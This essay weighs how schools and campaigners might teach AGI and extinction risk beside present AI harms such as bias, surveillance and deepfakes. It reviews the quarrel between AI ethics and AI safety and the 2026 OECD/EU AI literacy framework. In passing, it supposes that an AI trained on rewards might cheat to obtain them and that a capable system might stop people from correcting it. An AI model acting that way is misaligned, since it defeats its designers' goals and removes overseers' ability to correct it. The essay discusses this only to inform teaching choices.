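# Teaching AGI and existential risk alongside present AI harms

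## Background: the harms, the scenarios and the quarrel over them

A teacher with ten hours for artificial intelligence (AI) and society cannot cover every topic. Explaining how a chatbot produces its answers takes an hour or two. The other topics include privacy, face recognition, faked images and voices, biased decisions, jobs, copyright, companion apps, autonomous weapons and the electricity that data centres use. Some scientists and company heads would add the possibility that future AI systems could kill everyone, or leave humanity permanently without a say in its own affairs. Researchers have quarrelled since at least 2016 over how much attention this possibility deserves beside the damage that AI already does. Universities planning a degree and campaign groups planning a leaflet must also choose which of these topics to cover.

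### Present harms

Present harms are the damage that AI systems already do. People lose privacy when companies or governments use AI for surveillance, identifying and tracking them without their consent. The American company Clearview AI, for example, copied billions of photographs of faces from websites and sold police forces a tool for searching them. Disinformation is false material spread to deceive people, and AI makes it easier to produce. In January 2024, just before the New Hampshire primary, voters received telephone calls in which an imitation of President Joe Biden's voice told them not to vote. *Views on AI aren't binary* (Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, 2024) defines bias as a pattern in a system's behaviour that disproportionately favours or disfavours some people. Amazon, for example, abandoned an experimental recruiting tool after its engineers found that it marked down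 CVs containing the word "women's".

Some harms that AI is already causing have not been measured well. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), which more than 100 independent experts wrote for governments, describes AI-assisted scams, blackmail and fake intimate images as well documented, but finds little systematic data on how common or severe they are.

### AGI, superintelligence and existential risk

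Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is, roughly, an AI system that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people, but definitions differ. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) sets the bar at the range and skill of a well-educated adult and tests ten abilities, each worth a tenth of the score. OpenAI's GPT-4, released in 2023, scored 27%. GPT-5, from 2025, scored 57%, with zero for storing new long-term memories. Other definitions are based on economic output, or on how fast a system learns an unfamiliar skill. Aguilera Briones (2026), in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, checked the claim that the systems of 2024 and 2025 already amounted to AGI against several such definitions, and only the kind based on task performance supported it. A single author chose the definitions and did all the scoring, so the exercise is more an illustration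 than a result. Still, a student who asks whether we have AGI yet should be told that the answer depends on the definition.

Superintelligence is an AI system far more capable than the best human minds in nearly every field. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects. The word "existential" is ambiguous too, because, as Bristow and colleagues note, researchers who work on present harms also apply it to threats against a particular person or community. Two people who disagree about whether AI poses an existential risk may therefore mean different things by the term.

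Four scenarios recur in arguments about how AI could bring such a catastrophe about:

- Misuse: people deliberately use AI to cause harm, for instance to help make a biological weapon.
- Loss of control: AI systems pursue aims that people did not intend and can no longer correct.
- Concentration of power: a company, a government or a small group uses advanced AI to gain a hold over everyone else that no election or court can undo.
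- Accumulative risk: many smaller harms weaken society over time, with no single decisive event.

The scenarios overlap with the present harms. Misuse is both a present harm and a future risk. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026), which draws on incident records to August 2026, counts criminal misuse among the risks already visible in real incidents, but nobody knows how much AI would help a novice make a pathogen. Accumulative risk also overlaps with the present harms, because it consists of those harms added together.

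For years researchers sorted AI's harms and risks into "near-term" and "long-term" issues, and some still do. Prunkl and Whittlestone (2020), in *Beyond Near- and Long-Term*, showed that these labels combine four separate matters: how advanced the AI is, how far off its effects are, how certain they are, and how extreme. This hides cases that fall in between, such as today's decision-making systems producing an inequality that lasts for generations. The labels are also increasingly inaccurate about time. Bias will not go away soon, so "near-term" understates how long it will last. Häggström (2024), in *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety*, points out that many experts had moved their estimates for the decisive breakthrough from decades away to less than ten years away, so "long-term" no longer describes it well.

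### How AI ethics and AI safety came to be rivals

Two research communities grew up around these concerns. AI ethics deals mainly with present harms and draws on applied ethics, critical theory and the social study of science and technology. AI safety deals mainly with catastrophic risk. Its early influences were the philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose book *Superintelligence* appeared in 2014, and the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky. Many of its members belong to effective altruism, a movement that aims to do the most good with the resources available. According to *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025), when a system does harm, safety researchers tend to look for a badly specified objective, while ethics researchers tend to look for the historical inequality that the system has absorbed and spread.

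The names "AI ethics" for work on present harms and "AI safety" for work on existential risk do not fit well. A wrongful arrest caused by a faulty face match is a safety problem in the ordinary sense of the word, and protecting future generations is an ethical question. Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) argue in *What Is AI Safety?* that "AI safety" should cover all work on preventing harm from AI, including bias and privacy. They concede that many people in the field do not use the term that way.

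The dispute is older than ChatGPT. In 2015 Andrew Ng, a prominent machine-learning researcher, compared worry about advanced AI to worry about overpopulation on Mars. A year later, Crawford and Calo argued in *There is a blind spot in AI research* that fears about AI's future effects were distracting researchers from the real risks of systems already in use. By 2018 the risk researcher Seth Baum had sorted the field into "presentists" and "futurists". *The State of AI Ethics Report (June 2020)* called the split a "sore and contentious" subject. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson joined OpenAI in 2022 to work on safety. That November he told an audience that the two fields "despise each other", and that until a few months earlier he had thought they were more or less the same.

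Two public statements followed in the spring of 2023. The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter dated 22 March, asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and asked governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories would not. It has gathered 31,810 signatures. The letter raises propaganda and lost jobs before loss of control, and it never uses the word "extinction". Its first footnote cites *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, a well-known ethics critique of language models, alongside Bostrom's book. Ethics researchers still objected that the letter favoured speculative risks over harms that the industry was already causing.

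The second statement left much less room for other concerns. On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety declared in its one-sentence *Statement on AI Risk* that reducing "the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", on a level with pandemics and nuclear war. The signatories included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most cited computer scientists alive, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. The Center said in the accompanying *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) that the world must also address the harms people already feel, but the statement itself spread more widely. The Los Angeles Times reported it under the headline *Big names in AI warn of risk of extinction from technology* (2023), and asked in the same headline whether the warning was a marketing ploy.

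Bristow and colleagues recorded each side's complaints about the other in this period. They treat the two camps as caricatures that had nonetheless taken hold. They withheld some references to protect the people involved, which suggests how heated the dispute was.

Critics on the ethics side said that safety researchers accepted the industry's hype, attached probabilities to catastrophes without data, and rarely explained how an AI system would cause one. They described safety researchers as a narrow group, mostly white, male, affluent and highly educated, who worried about extinction because it was the one AI harm likely to affect them. Some critics traced the whole AI safety programme to eugenics. Critics also objected that people who had spent careers documenting algorithmic harm had struggled for funding, and that some had suffered professionally for speaking up, while companies that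 had penalised such people now invested in the concerns of AI safety. Talk of extinction, they added, made those companies' products sound immensely powerful and drew regulators' attention away from copyright and surveillance.

Safety researchers complained mainly that their opponents dismissed the danger without arguing against it. They said opponents called their concerns a fetish or a religion and waved away language models as "spicy autocorrect", when their worry was what such models might become once engineers built autonomous agents on top of them. They also resented being accused of a corrupt ideology. In their view, the accusation lumped together largely unrelated ideas, and even if it were fair, the risk would be just as real. Some felt that colleagues punished them for raising the matter in good faith.

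Two differences underlay the quarrel. The safety side expected that people would eventually build agents that nobody could control, while the ethics side thought the chance of this was negligible for the foreseeable future. They also disagreed about whether to help the greatest number of people, including future generations, or those who carry the heaviest burdens now. The two sides agreed on much else; both wanted regulation and distrusted the companies' promises.

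Häggström, who places himself mostly on the safety side, had planned to describe a symmetrical feud, but changed his mind when he found that demands for the other side to stop talking came overwhelmingly from the ethics side. His count deserves some caution because he is a partisan, and Bristow and colleagues do record safety advocates belittling bias as a "pet issue". But his distinction between disputing someone's priorities and asking them to stop talking is useful for anyone drawing up a syllabus.

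The division shows in co-authorship. Roytburg and Miller examined 6,442 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025 and found that more than 80% of collaborations stayed within one field. Only 5% of papers accounted for over 85% of the connections between the two fields. This is weak evidence of hostility, since specialists of any kind tend to write with each other. However, among authors with at least two papers, about half had used terms from both fields.

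### Three questions that the quarrel runs together

People in this debate often switch between three questions without saying so: which risk is greater, which deserves more research money, and which belongs in a lesson.

The size of a risk depends on how likely it is, how bad it would be, and values such as how much weight to give people not yet born. Hinton considers the replacement of humans by more intelligent machines a more serious threat than bias, but adds that bias is happening now and needs urgent attention. Agreeing with him does not settle which work to fund.

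Decisions about research funding also depend on whether the work would achieve anything and how many people are already doing it. Prunkl and Whittlestone give the example of Oren Etzioni, a computer scientist who argued against Bostrom in 2016 by citing a survey in which experts did not expect superhuman AI soon. Two other researchers replied that Bostrom's argument had never depended on its coming soon. Prunkl and Whittlestone thought the real disagreement was about how important and feasible it was to start working on the problem then. Ng's remark about Mars makes most sense as a similar point, since he asked how anyone could worry productively about a problem so remote. Someone may consider extinction the gravest danger but doubt that present research can reduce it, while someone who thinks it improbable may still want to pay for a few dozen researchers as a precaution.

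A lesson, unlike a grant, is meant to help students of a particular age understand something and perhaps act on it. The choice of topic should therefore take into account whether the students will meet the problem themselves, whether the evidence is firm enough to teach, and how the lesson will affect them. Nuclear war could kill vastly more people than fraudulent emails, but that comparison barely helps a teacher plan an hour for eleven-year-olds. The hour may well be better spent on fraudulent emails, and nobody would take that choice to mean that they are the greater danger.

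The complaint about distraction also applies differently to teaching, because class time is fixed. Crowding out is the claim that attention to one kind of risk reduces the attention, money or policy given to another. Häggström explains why this need not hold for research. Alarm about catastrophe may make people care more about AI's effects in general, which could bring more attention to ethics too. Whether it does is an empirical question. In a ten-hour course, however, an hour spent on superintelligence leaves one less for topics such as face recognition, unless one lesson can cover both.

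Teachers, universities and campaigners can choose among four main approaches to teaching present AI harms and extinction risk. The first is to teach present harms and leave extinction out, because those harms are documented and accessible to students. Supporters of the second make extinction central because they think nothing else in the course could matter as much if the warnings are right. The third is to teach both as one subject, since the same systems, companies and failures of oversight contribute to both. The fourth is to teach the dispute itself and have students weigh the reasons on each side and reach their own conclusions.

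## What school frameworks ask pupils to learn about AI risk

Teachers usually base AI courses on existing curricula, lesson packs and the lists of skills that education authorities publish. The people who write these materials have already partly decided whether pupils learn about present harms or extinction.

On 18 June 2026 the European Commission and the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body of mostly rich countries, launched *Empowering Learners for the Age of AI* (OECD and European Union, 2026) for primary and secondary schools. It describes AI literacy, meaning the knowledge, skills and attitudes that let a person understand, use and judge AI, and lists competences, the things pupils should learn to do. It deals at length with bias, false information, privacy and energy use. The glossary has an entry for AGI, but loss of control and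 extinction appear in none of the competences.

### How the framework works

The framework has no legal force, and its publishers expect schools to adapt it, but it may still influence schools through testing. PISA, the OECD's international study of fifteen-year-olds, will assess media and AI literacy for the first time in 2029. The framework contributes to that assessment, according to its German edition, the OECD and European Union's *Lernende für das KI-Zeitalter befähigen* (2026). The test will have a wider scope than the framework, measuring how critically pupils navigate digital media that AI systems increasingly influence. A ministry that wants good results in 2029 will therefore have much more reason to teach pupils about faked videos than about superintelligence.

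The two bodies published a draft in May 2025 and asked for comments. More than 2,000 people from over 100 countries responded, including the education ministries of eleven EU member states. Teachers made up 41% of online survey respondents, and young people no more than 6%. In *Empowering Learners for the Age of AI*, the post announcing the final version, Rowe (2026) reports that respondents wanted something flexible that teachers could use in class, rather than another school subject, and more attention to pupils' well-being. So the final version has a classroom example for every level of every competence, and some of the activities need no computer.

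There are 19 competences in four domains:

- Engage with AI (seven competences): recognising AI in daily life, checking what it produces, and judging its effects on people and the environment.
- Create with AI (four): using AI to develop one's own ideas, with attention to copyright and authenticity.
- Manage AI (four): deciding which tasks to give to an AI system, and supervising how it does them.
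- Shape AI (four): examining, testing and improving AI systems. The draft called this domain "Designing AI", as Computing at School's *Empowering Learners for the Age of AI* (2025) records.

Each competence has a basic, an intermediate and an advanced level. The levels do not correspond to ages or school years, because pupils start with different amounts of knowledge and experience. A nine-year-old and a fifteen-year-old might both begin at the basic level. Teachers therefore have to decide for themselves how old pupils should be before they learn about a particular risk.

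### The risks that pupils study

Ethics appears in all four domains rather than in a separate unit. Pupils consider who benefits from a system and who might suffer from it, usually using a product they know as the example. The table lists the main risks in the competences, with one classroom activity for each.

| Risk | What pupils do | Level |
|---|---|---|
| Biased decisions | Explore why face recognition works better for some groups than for others | Intermediate |
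| Disinformation | Evaluate real cases in which people used AI to influence an event | Advanced |
| Narrowed information | Discuss how recommendations on social media might affect voting | Advanced |
| Manipulative design | Look through chatbot screenshots for "streak" counts and overly agreeable replies | Advanced |
| Loss of privacy | Weigh personal discounts against an AI tool's use of someone's browsing history | Intermediate |
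| Errors and invented facts | Check AI restaurant tips for a tourist against other sources | Intermediate |
| Harm to artists | Discuss AI music that imitates a famous performer | Basic |
| Environmental damage | Compare the energy used to train large models with that of a household | Intermediate |
| Misplaced trust in automation | Decide when a person should overrule a self-driving car | Intermediate |
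| Loss of control, extinction | No activity | None |

The competence on bias is demanding at its advanced level, where pupils analyse how companies or institutions may build AI systems "to serve particular interests" and how those systems might affect people's opportunities. This partly covers the concentration-of-power scenario, although the classroom example is about false information on social media.

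The introduction and the list of skills also mention risks that have no competence of their own, including cyberbullying, deepfakes (realistic faked images, audio or video) and dependence on AI companions (chatbots that users talk to as they would to a friend). The OECD and European Union cite a survey by Common Sense Media, an American non-profit, in which 72% of teenagers had used an AI companion and some of those had chosen it over a person for a serious conversation. Another worry is that pupils who let AI do their thinking will produce better work without learning much from it.

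The framework also leaves out several present harms. No competence deals with fraud, cyberattacks, autonomous weapons or job losses. Face recognition appears as an example of a system that is less accurate for some groups, and a lesson could follow that example closely without mentioning that the police or a government might use an accurate system to track people. The framework mostly covers AI that pupils use themselves or meet in daily life, which excludes many present harms as well as future ones.

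This is a defensible way to choose, because pupils can check an AI answer against a trusted source the same evening and look at their own "for you" page more critically. It also suits the teachers available. In the OECD's 2024 survey of teachers, only about one in three used AI, and almost 40% had received training on it. A teacher who has just learned how a recommendation system works can run the lesson on music apps with some confidence. A lesson on whether advanced AI might escape human control would be considerably harder for the same teacher to run.

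### Where AGI appears, and what comes closest to loss of control

The term AGI appears in the glossary but in none of the competences. The glossary defines it as AI systems that can match or exceed the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult, and adds that no such systems currently exist. This definition is close to the standard Hendrycks and colleagues used, although the glossary credits an explanatory page by IBM. The claim that no such systems exist was reasonable under that definition when the framework went to press, but it could be out of date before the first PISA test.

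The passages closest to loss of control are in the domain called Manage AI. Pupils there "monitor and adjust AI use to maintain oversight", and in one activity they watch videos of self-driving cars and discuss "when human judgement should override the algorithm". In both cases a person can overrule the machine, and pupils learn when to do so. The loss of control that worries safety researchers is a situation in which people can no longer overrule the machine.

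The subtitle of Shape AI, "Improve AI systems to reflect human values", could also describe a research programme on alignment, the attempt to make AI systems pursue the aims that people intend. In its much more modest activities, pupils suggest changes to a tool that predicts demand for library books, or design a model that warns people with asthma about local air conditions. They choose the data, test the system and revise it in response to feedback. These are good design exercises, and they teach that people are responsible for what a system does, but none of them involves a system that resists correction.

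The framework already contains many of the ideas a teacher would need to go further. Pupils learn that some systems improve by trial and error, guided by rewards (reinforcement learning). They also learn that AI systems differ in how much they do on their own, that using AI can have effects the user did not intend, and that some algorithms are difficult or impossible to explain. These points give the first half of the argument about loss of control. A system that learns from rewards may find a way to get them that its designers did not want. If the designers cannot see how it reaches its results, they may not notice. The more it does without supervision, the more damage it can cause before someone intervenes.

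The second half of the argument is that a sufficiently capable system might prevent people from correcting it. The framework does not cover this step, which the two research communities disagreed about most sharply. A class could study the first half using present systems and then debate the second.

Under one competence, pupils learn to correct phrases such as "AI thinks" and "AI understands", and to describe AI as a tool that produces outputs from patterns in data. This is sensible advice for teenagers who confide in chatbots, but it could make the argument about loss of control harder to follow. A pupil could easily conclude that a tool without intentions cannot do anything its owner does not want. The argument does not depend on AI being conscious or having wishes like a person's, just as a chess program can find winning moves without wishing to win.

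One of the knowledge statements behind the competences is that AI only simulates critical thinking, ethical reasoning and originality. I would be even more cautious about this statement.

The four works cited for this claim date from 2016 to 2023, which is old for evidence about what AI systems can do. Philosophers also disagree about what separates simulating a skill from having it.

The publishers give no reason for leaving extinction out. They want the framework to outlast particular tools and trends, and they list fears and misconceptions about AI among the obstacles to teaching it well, without saying which fears. Neither remark means they judged the danger to be small. They evidently knew some of the literature on catastrophic risk, because the references include the first *International AI Safety Report*, from 2025. The framework cites Bengio, who chaired that report, for the point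 that some algorithms are hard to explain.

Schools are free to add the topic. The OECD and European Union encourage teachers to choose their own emphasis and suggest that families use the framework to discuss AI topics that may not come up at school. Some teachers already have pupils debate the question of extinction.

### Two meanings of "safety"

In school materials, "AI safety" usually means pupils' safe use of AI rather than the dangers of powerful AI systems. Experience AI, for example, is a set of free lessons from Google DeepMind and the Raspberry Pi Foundation, a British educational charity. Its AI safety lessons cover personal data, media literacy and the responsible use of generative AI, the kind that produces text, images or sound.

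UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education and culture, uses similar language. Its 2024 competency framework for students, one of the works the OECD and the Commission drew on, lists twelve competencies in four groups: a human-centred mindset, the ethics of AI, AI techniques and applications, and AI system design. The twelve include "safe and responsible use" and "human agency", and the second could include a discussion of whether people will stay in control of AI. None of the twelve titles mentions AGI or catastrophe, though titles are only a rough guide to what lessons cover.

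The word "safety" occurs once in the 2026 framework's competences and their classroom examples, in an example about a navigation app that sends more traffic through certain neighbourhoods. This example is still closer to what safety researchers study than a lesson on passwords is, because the harm comes from the system's own behaviour. The app does what it should for the driver but harms people who never installed it.

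Both meanings of "AI safety" are legitimate, and both fit the broad definition that Harding and Kirk-Giannini defend. But a school can truthfully report that its pupils have studied AI safety when they have heard nothing about how advanced systems behave. A course description that says "using AI safely" or "risks from advanced AI" avoids the confusion.

### Who helps to write the materials

CodeAI, an American non-profit known until recently as Code.org, supported work on the 2026 framework. The OECD and European Union credit seven of its staff for work on project management, research, drafting and handling feedback. The European Commission paid part of the cost. Technology companies including Microsoft, Amazon and Google have long donated to Code.org, so an organisation with ties to the industry helped produce a document that may influence what schools in many countries teach about the industry's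 products.

The worry is that such an organisation will treat pupils as future customers and say little about whatever might put them off. Eight of the 19 competences, those in Create with AI and Manage AI, are mainly about using AI for one's own work or deciding what to delegate to it. The framework also uses company material as evidence. To show how common AI is among teenagers, it cites a 2025 survey by Google and the youth agency Livity, in which 96% of Europeans aged 16 to 18 used AI tools at least a few times a week for learning and creative tasks. The Eurostat release cited next to it reports that 64% of people aged 16 to 24 used AI in 2025. The two figures do not strictly contradict each other, because the age groups differ and the methods may too, but the higher one makes the need for lessons look more urgent.

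The publishers say that an international group of experts kept the framework in line with research and classroom practice. The group had twelve members, most of them from universities, public bodies and educational organisations. The only member from a technology company, a representative of Lenovo, took part until March 2025, two months before the draft came out.

The framework's content gives this account some support. It teaches pupils to spot the features that keep them talking to a chatbot, and that training data may include private information collected without consent. A framework written to please AI companies would be unlikely to include either lesson. It also cites *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* and several other standard works of AI ethics. Rowe stresses that pupils should learn when not to use AI, and that refusing it can be a responsible choice. AI companies could still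 have influenced the framework in less obvious ways, for example in how much time pupils spend using AI products compared with studying the companies that make them.

The absence of extinction from the frameworks is poor evidence of such influence, because companies could have reasons to include or omit it. A company selling chatbots to schools may prefer that pupils not hear its product mentioned alongside nuclear war. But if talk of extinction works as advertising, as some ethics critics complain, a sponsor would want it included. A sponsor's public position is also a poor guide to what its lessons cover. Google DeepMind's head signed the 2023 statement on the risk of extinction, but the AI safety lessons the company helped to create are about data, media and responsible use.

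## The case for teaching present harms and leaving extinction out

Unlike the publishers of the 2026 framework, researchers in AI ethics have given reasons for not dwelling on extinction, most famously in a reply to the 2023 pause letter. Those who wrote the reply include the linguist Emily Bender, the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell, who once oversaw Google's research on ethical AI. They had earlier written the paper *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, which the letter cites. Gebru left Google in a dispute over the paper and later founded the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR), which published the reply.

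DAIR's reply (2023) blames the letter's concerns on "a dangerous ideology called longtermism that ignores the actual harms" of AI systems in use. Longtermism is the view that the far future should weigh very heavily in present decisions. DAIR says the letter ignores three ongoing harms: the exploitation of workers and taking of data by companies, the spread of synthetic media, and the concentration of power among a few people. This is a little unfair, since the letter mentions propaganda and, as DAIR acknowledges, calls for watermarks on synthetic material. DAIR wants laws that make companies disclose their training data and take responsibility for what their products produce. It also wants a say for the people AI already affects, such as gig workers and artists whose work companies have taken. Mitchell made the point more personally in Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing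 their research* (2023): "Ignoring active harms right now is a privilege that some of us don't have."

Bender also objects to calling the quarrel a "schism", which implies that the two sides were once united. She called such talk "ahistorical" in the title of a 2023 essay, and the history mostly supports her. According to *Whose Safety?* (Silva, 2026), AI ethics grew out of studies of discrimination by systems already in use, while AI safety developed mainly outside universities. The word matters for teaching because it suggests that the two are halves of one subject and each deserve half the lesson. If AI safety is a separate movement with its own assumptions, a teacher of AI ethics does not have to give it equal time.

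AI safety has also become a larger research field than AI ethics, at least by Silva's count. She used a language model to sort the abstracts of 69,290 conference papers from 2020 to 2025, and the share about safety rose from 0.5% to 6.4%. Only 11% of the safety papers mentioned harms that affect society directly, against 78% of the ethics papers, but part of that gap exists because Silva defined ethics papers as those about harms to people and groups. The growth of safety research is better evidence than this gap that attention has shifted, although much of the research is about securing or interpreting AI systems and has little to do with extinction.

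These authors were mostly writing about research and regulation. Applied to teaching, their case consists of four arguments, which do not all support the same conclusion.

### Documented harms and identifiable victims

- Premise: Teachers with little time should choose harms that researchers have documented and whose victims people can identify.
- Premise: Many present harms meet this standard, and extinction does not.
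- Conclusion: Teachers with little time should teach present harms and leave extinction out.

The evidence for the second premise is good. Silva cites a health-care algorithm that referred too few Black patients for extra care. *Responsible AI & Tech Justice* (White, Scott and Koshy, 2024), a Kapor Foundation guide for American schools, recommends a news report about a false face match that led police to arrest a woman who was eight months pregnant. A class can discuss what happened to her, who made the mistake and what should have stopped it.

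Nothing comparable exists for extinction. Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) reviewed 81 peer-reviewed papers on AI and existential risk and found "bold yet often unsubstantiated claims", including speculative calculations of when a catastrophe might happen. In some of the papers, the danger depended on machines becoming conscious, which the usual argument about loss of control does not require. The review is limited as a judgement of the scenarios themselves, because its search dates from September 2024 and it left out the blogs, books and commentaries where, as Bareis and colleagues note, most of this debate takes place.

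The argument's weak point is its first premise. Nobody can document the victims of an extinction in advance, and a rule that admits only documented harms would exclude every disaster that people have so far prevented. Schools teach about nuclear war between great powers, though it has never happened. The premise is a much more convincing reason to spend most of the teaching time on present harms than to leave extinction out entirely.

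Applied consistently, the same standard would also remove some present harms from the course, or at least shorten the lessons on them. The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor looked at 78 election deepfakes in 2024 and concluded in an essay that political misinformation "is not an AI problem". A teacher who leaves out extinction for lack of evidence should be equally careful about telling pupils that deepfakes decide elections.

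### Talk of extinction as advertising

- Premise: Talk of extinction makes AI products look immensely powerful and presents them as beings with aims of their own.
- Premise: People who see the products this way trust them too much, and they blame the machine when they should blame the company.
- Conclusion: Lessons on extinction help the companies to sell their products and avoid responsibility, so teachers should not give them.

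DAIR's reply contains both premises. DAIR objects to phrases such as "powerful digital minds" because they suggest that a sentient being produced the text, which leads people to believe what a chatbot tells them. It adds, "Accountability properly lies not with the artifacts but with their builders." If a chatbot gives a teenager dangerous medical advice, a pupil who thinks of it as a mind may wonder why it wanted to do that. DAIR would want the pupil to ask why the company released the chatbot, what data the company trained it on and who checked it.

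The warning could be true even if the companies benefit from it. A vaccine manufacturer profits when people fear a disease, but doctors do not judge how dangerous the disease is by the manufacturer's profits. The pause letter would also have been an odd advertisement, since it asked the companies to stop work on their best products.

Some of the people giving the warning have left the industry. Hinton resigned from Google in 2023 to speak freely about the dangers. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who left Anthropic, has pledged to give away his equity in the company, according to Zvi's weekly newsletter, *AI #195*. Their warnings are hard to explain as sales talk. It is more reasonable to suspect that motive in the company heads who signed the extinction statement and went on building the systems it was about.

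Whether a lesson on loss of control shifts blame away from companies depends on how the teacher presents the scenario. A company that knowingly builds a system it cannot control is more responsible than one that makes an honest mistake, so the lesson could just as well make pupils more critical of companies. The teacher would have to say "the company trained the system to win, and it found a way to cheat" instead of "the AI decided to cheat". The concern about blame is a good reason to choose words carefully, but it does not justify leaving the topic out.

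### The community behind the scenarios

- Premise: The extinction scenarios, and the priority given to them, come from a small and wealthy community with unusual values.
- Premise: Schools should not teach the priorities of such a community as though everyone shared them.
- Conclusion: Schools should leave the scenarios out.

Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres made the best-known version of this argument in 2024. They traced the race to build AGI to seven overlapping ideologies, which they call the TESCREAL bundle: transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Followers of several of these hope people will use technology to become something better than human. DAIR's *The TESCREAL Bundle*, an introduction to the paper, traces the effort to build AGI back to the Anglo-American eugenics movement of the twentieth century. Eugenicists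 wanted to improve the human population by controlling who had children, and Gebru and Torres think the movement's racism, ableism and other prejudices survive among people building AGI. Torres argues in *The Acronym Behind Our Wildest AI Dreams and Nightmares* that AGI enthusiasts and "doomers" have the same origins. On this account, both groups expect machines to bring paradise or ruin, and neither gives much attention to the people present systems harm.

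Cremer and Kemp (2021) reached a related conclusion in *Democratising Risk*. Both worked in the field, at institutes in Oxford and Cambridge that study global catastrophes. They showed how much the field depended on a few rich donors. Elon Musk gave $10 million to start the Future of Life Institute, and Open Philanthropy, founded by two billionaires, had by 2021 granted $196 million for work on potential risks from AI, though not all of these risks were existential.

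Cremer and Kemp also showed how values enter the definition of existential risk. Bostrom's version counts any permanent failure to reach "technological maturity" as an existential catastrophe. If people lived sustainably and fairly for another billion years without major technical progress, that would fall in the same category as extinction in a nuclear war. Most people would probably find this absurd. Cremer and Kemp suspect that few people hold the three beliefs behind the definition, which are transhumanism, strong longtermism and total utilitarianism, the doctrine that the best outcome is the one with the most total well-being.

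Silva also asks who decides what counts as a catastrophe. Leading AI companies publish frameworks listing the dangers that would make them stop or add safeguards. Most include biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, but not discrimination, however widespread. Silva found two exceptions, from Nvidia and Cohere. She also quotes the physicist Max Tegmark, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, answering a question about dangers such as biometric surveillance: "once we're all extinct, you know, all these other issues cease to even matter." People living under that surveillance can easily hear this as a reason never to address their problem.

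All this may be accurate, but it does not settle whether advanced AI could kill everyone. Cremer and Kemp say plainly that a view is not wrong just because it is unrepresentative. They call the study of human extinction "vital" and want researchers to separate it from transhumanist ethics and open it to a wider public. People can want to prevent extinction without believing in space colonisation, and Bristow and colleagues similarly distinguish the general idea of AI safety from the version that critics of TESCREAL attack.

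The label also has problems. Mindplex Magazine's *Against Contractionism* objects that the label attributes the worst views of anyone in the bundle to everyone in it. Globaia's *A field guide to the ideologies behind the AGI race*, which turns the paper into a lesson for the general public, is more careful. In its notes, Globaia points out that not everyone associated with the ideologies holds all the views described, and that many people who work on AI do not know how close they are to these ideologies.

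One argument in *The TESCREAL Bundle* does not depend on anyone's motives. According to Jaiswal's (2025) summary, Gebru and Torres object to AGI as a system with "undefined" applications. Engineers can test a bridge because they know what it has to carry, and they can test a translation program on translations. They cannot test a system that is supposed to do everything this way. This is an argument that AGI would be unsafe, and pupils would first have to learn what AGI is to follow it.

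### What pupils can act on

- Premise: Pupils should come away from a lesson able to do something about what they have learned.
- Premise: They can act on present harms, but they can do nothing about superintelligence.
- Conclusion: Their lessons should be about present harms.

Supporters of this argument see refusal as a form of action. White and colleagues want pupils to learn about an "individual and collective right to refusal", which could mean turning off an app's access to their location or asking the school not to buy a face-recognition system. In her lecture *Resisting Dehumanization in the Age of "AI"*, Bender (2026) urges humanities scholars to resist calls to use AI in their own teaching. Few companies that fund AI lessons would urge this. In its reply, DAIR also treats action as possible, describing the race to build larger systems as a set of choices made for profit, which laws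 can change.

The second premise exaggerates how much more pupils can do about present harms than about extinction. A fourteen-year-old can check a suspicious video, but can do no more about a bank's biased mortgage software than about superintelligence. Both problems call for laws, and pupils can write to politicians about either. Schools also teach about pandemics and climate change, which no pupil can stop alone. The argument is strongest for young children, particularly if a frightening lesson leaves them feeling helpless, and weakest for computer science students, some of whom will soon build AI systems.

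### AI as a normal technology

In their April 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor doubt the more dramatic forecasts because they see AI as a tool that people can and should keep under control, and they expect it to transform society over decades. They consider this the most likely course but admit that they cannot be certain of it. Their use of "normal" includes technologies as important as electricity and the internet.

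The argument separates what AI can do from what people do with it. Narayanan describes four stages in O'Reilly's *Is AI a "Normal Technology"?*:

1. Researchers improve what the models can do.
2. Companies turn the models into products that work reliably enough to sell.
3. Early users find out what the products are good for and where they fail.
4. Whole industries, and sometimes the law, adapt.

The last stage takes longest. Factory owners gained little when they first replaced steam with electricity. The large gains came after they realised that electricity could power many small machines, each placed where the work required it. Narayanan and Kapoor expect similar delays with AI, even if the models improve quickly. They also find the usual idea of superintelligence incoherent, and predict that a growing share of human work will be controlling AI systems.

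Interest in their essay rose after OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025 and disappointed many users. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, published that September, they called the new interest strange, because one product should not change anyone's mind about the long-term course of AI. In August 2026 they reported early evidence from two case studies that AI agents could not yet do open-ended AI research.

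Kapoor and Narayanan made their most important clarification in May 2026, in reply to *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* (Thompson, 2026). Thompson agreed that AI was changing the economy slowly, but thought its risks were abnormal because dangerous new abilities can surprise even the developers. In *AI as Normal Technology*, the newsletter that now shares the essay's name, Kapoor and Narayanan answered that slow adoption had only ever been their argument about jobs. A criminal can misuse a new model without waiting for industries to adapt. They judge the risk of misuse by whether a new ability helps attackers more than defenders, and by how well society prepares.

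They still oppose drastic restrictions on what companies may release. Nuclear controls worked to some extent because bombs need enriched uranium, which is hard to get. AI has no equivalent ingredient, and they expect rival states to match the leading systems within months. They would prefer governments to strengthen society's defences through ordinary policy.

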